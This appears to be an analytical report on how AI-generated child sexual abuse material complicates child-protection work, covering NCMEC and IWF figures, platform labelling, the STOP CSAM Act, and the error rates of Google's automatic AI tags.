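If investigators dismiss a real image as synthetic, they may leave a child with an abuser. It is therefore safer to treat a doubtful image as real until there is good evidence that it isn't. But searching for a child who does not exist leaves officers less time for other reports, which may involve real children.

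Police could overlook a real child if a platform wrongly labelled a photograph as AI-generated. Pfefferkorn imagined this case in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025), with an officer giving the photograph low priority because it was "just" AI. A correct label could carry the same risk. John Shehan warned that offenders might abuse a real child and then alter the images with AI so that no one could identify the victim. A platform could correctly report that AI had altered such an image even though the child still needed rescue.

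Whether the child is real also affects what prosecutors can charge. US prosecutors can use the federal child pornography statutes when an image shows an identifiable child, but fully synthetic images fall under an obscenity law, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). In *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal court dismissed as unconstitutional a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, but let the production and distribution charges stand. Defendants may also claim that genuine photographs are AI-generated. The IWF says such arguments are still limited in CSAM cases, and identifying the child would strongly counter them.

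### Real victims of AI-generated images

NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM. Its web page on generative AI says they were identified in 2024 and 2025 alone, while its annual report gives the same number for the period since 2023. Both can be right only if few or none were identified in 2023.

In many of these cases, the offender knew the child and had direct access to them. An altered picture can therefore lead police to someone in a position to abuse a child, even if the event in the picture never happened. John Shehan testified that an AI platform had reported a user who tried to sexualise ordinary pictures of minors. The user was a doctor who may have had direct access to children.

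The true number of victims is probably much higher than 275. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI-generated images depicting child sexual abuse turning up* reports that in a single Minnesota case, federal prosecutors have identified 100 child victims of a man accused of using AI to alter photographs. Either NCMEC's total includes those children, and one defendant accounts for more than a third of it, or it omits a large group already known to prosecutors.

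Survivors of earlier abuse can also appear in new synthetic images. The IWF's analysts say they can often tell that such an image is synthetic only because they know the child and know that what it shows never happened. This method does not work for children they have never seen before.

### Platforms leave most of the labelling to NCMEC

Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff marked more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated. Platforms marked just over 11,000, although the CyberTipline form had included an option for this since October 2023.

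The 158,000 files are about 0.2% of the 77.1 million that NCMEC had labelled by the end of 2025. Many of the labelled files date from before AI image generators became widely available, so the share for 2023 to 2025 must be higher, though no more than about 1%.

Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that mainstream platforms reported the CSAM they discovered but did not systematically try to establish whether it was AI-generated, which left that work to NCMEC and the police. The researchers interviewed 52 people, including platform staff, police officers, educators and victims, between mid-2024 and early 2025, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

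Platforms had several reasons not to label AI-generated CSAM themselves. They must report CSAM whether or not AI made it, and labelling it correctly brings them no reward. Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote the study, added in Techdirt that platforms may not want moderators to spend longer looking at deeply disturbing images, and may fear labelling a real child as synthetic. One company that did label its reports still relied on people to decide. Platforms may also be reporting images they had no part in making. In March 2024, more than 70% of reports about AI-generated CSAM came from traditional platforms where the material was circulating, rather than from AI services.

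Platform staff told the Stanford researchers that they thought AI-generated CSAM was still rare on their services. Most also thought it had obvious signs of being synthetic, which makes their impression more credible, but they would not notice images without those signs unless they checked for them. By 2026 the IWF's analysts no longer saw irregularities in most generated images, apart from minor blurring, though videos with several people still contained errors. The staff may have been right in early 2025, but those signs are no longer reliable.

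The version of the STOP CSAM Act introduced in Congress in 2025 would require platforms to indicate in their reports, where the information was reasonably available, whether anyone had used AI or other software to create or alter an image. A platform that knowingly left this out could be fined $50,000 to $250,000. Pfefferkorn objected that the wording would cover a photograph of a child in present danger that someone had merely converted to black and white. Platforms would probably label far more than 11,000 files, but police would learn little from the label because it would apply to both that photograph and an image of an imaginary child.

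### How far police can rely on Google's tags

The automatic tags that Google announced in August 2026 could relieve analysts of some of this work. According to Brooks, Google's partners said that manually checking whether an image was real, synthetic or a mixture could slow the response to children in urgent need. In thirty days, Google's classifiers tagged about 50,000 files, or about 6% of those they analysed. The tagged files came from about 11% of the 53,000 reports that Google sent to NCMEC, or some 5,800 reports, with an average of between eight and nine tagged files each.

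At that rate, Google would tag as many files in a little over three months as NCMEC's staff marked in three years. The comparison suggests that NCMEC's total understates what is circulating now, but it doesn't show by how much. Google's month came after the period NCMEC counted, and AI-generated material may have become more common in between. Google may also have counted repeated copies of the same file, and some of its tags are surely wrong.

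Even a fairly accurate classifier could make many mistakes. Suppose Google's classifiers analyse 830,000 files, of which 50,000 (about 6%) are synthetic and the rest are ordinary camera images, and they misclassify 5% of each kind.

| What the file is | Tagged as AI-generated | Not tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (50,000) | 47,500 | 2,500 |
| Camera image (780,000) | 39,000 | 741,000 |

Of the 86,500 tagged files, 45% are camera images of real children, so if police ignored every tagged file, they would set aside about 39,000 such images.

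Google reported only 50,000 tags, so its classifiers can't have worked exactly like this. If they mislabeled 5% of synthetic files and 5% of all other files, only about 9,400 of the files would have been synthetic and about 41,000 of the tags would have been mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, about 42,600 files would have been synthetic and about 7,900 tags would have been mistakes. Without the error rates, readers can't tell whether Google's 6% is close to the true share of AI-generated files or several times too high.

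Hash matching could correct many of the mistakes. If NCMEC has a 2007 record of an image, for example, its analysts know that no modern image generator made it. Google estimates that about 90% of the images in its reports are already known. If the same were true of the 39,000 wrongly tagged images in the table, and NCMEC's records showed that the known ones were photographs, about 3,900 new images would remain. Those would be the most dangerous to ignore, because they are the most likely to show a child whom nobody has found.

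Even when Google correctly tags an image as AI-generated, the image may show a real child, because Google applies the same tag to wholly and partly AI-generated images. One platform employee told the Stanford researchers that, even with considerable effort, it was extremely hard to tell whether an AI-generated image was entirely synthetic or based on a real child's likeness.

In a statement Google published with its announcement, John Shehan of NCMEC said the tags would help police prioritise cases involving real children who might be in immediate danger. Police can use the tags this way if a tag affects only the order in which they open reports, and if other evidence, such as a suspect's access to children, can move a tagged report back to the front.

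### Signs of strain, but no measured delay

In AlgorithmWatch's *In Small Towns Across France, Victims Face an Uphill Battle for Justice*, Catherine McShane of the IWF said analysts increasingly struggled to tell real images from AI-generated ones. ABC News' *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading* reported that investigators were already "spending hours" on the problem in 2024. By April 2026, Fortune (2026) described investigators as overwhelmed.

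The IWF's counts show that the material is increasing. In 2025, its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the analysts found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. Pandey gives the 2025 total as 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 in the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, but the increase is similar with either figure.

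These numbers are still small beside the IWF's total work. The 8,029 files equal about 2.5% of the number it added to its hash list in 2025. The numbers are probably too low, because analysts record a file as AI-generated only when its source or metadata shows that it is. The IWF also searches for CSAM itself, so its totals depend partly on where it looks.

The number of AI-generated files is a poor guide to the extra work, because analysts may also have to consider whether a genuine photograph is synthetic. NCMEC has not published how long these checks take, so the times used here are invented. If each of the 158,000 files NCMEC marked as AI-generated took five extra minutes, the total would be about 13,000 hours over three years, or the work of two or three full-time analysts. If checking whether a file was synthetic added ten seconds to each of the 14.6 million files NCMEC labelled in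 2025, it would take about 40,000 hours in one year, or the work of more than twenty people.

CVIP's caseload figures do not show the extra work either. In 2025 the programme began tracking more than 11,000 new cases of child sexual exploitation and referred more than 9,400 to police, including over 5,800 to forces outside the United States. Staca Shehan did not say how many involved AI, how long they took or why the other 1,600 or so were not referred. The workload is also likely to grow regardless of AI, because police can now send seized files to NCMEC electronically. Until the end of January 2026, they had to copy the files onto a drive and post it, and the cost and effort kept many forces from sending anything.

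Police also investigate material they know is synthetic. In February 2025, Europol supported an operation across 19 countries against a group distributing fully AI-generated CSAM, which led to 25 arrests and identified 273 suspects. The time officers spend on such cases is separate from the time they lose by mistaking a synthetic child for a real one.

The IWF goes further and says that distinguishing synthetic images from photographs takes significant time and delays help for children in immediate danger. It cites a web page by Our Rescue, an anti-trafficking charity, and gives no figure for the delay. Neither NCMEC nor Google has given one, and no measurement of the hours lost appears to be public. There also appears to be no publicly documented case of police searching for a child who turned out not to exist.

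The lack of a known case like this is only weak evidence that none has happened. When a search fails, police rarely learn whether the child was imaginary, and the case may remain unsolved. If they wrongly dismiss a photograph as synthetic, they may never learn that the child was real. Delays are also hard to see in the cases NCMEC publishes. Police found the boy in Oklahoma within hours of the referral, but a similar case that month, in which a company's name on a T-shirt led to a girl in Pennsylvania, took weeks. Shehan did not mention AI in either case.
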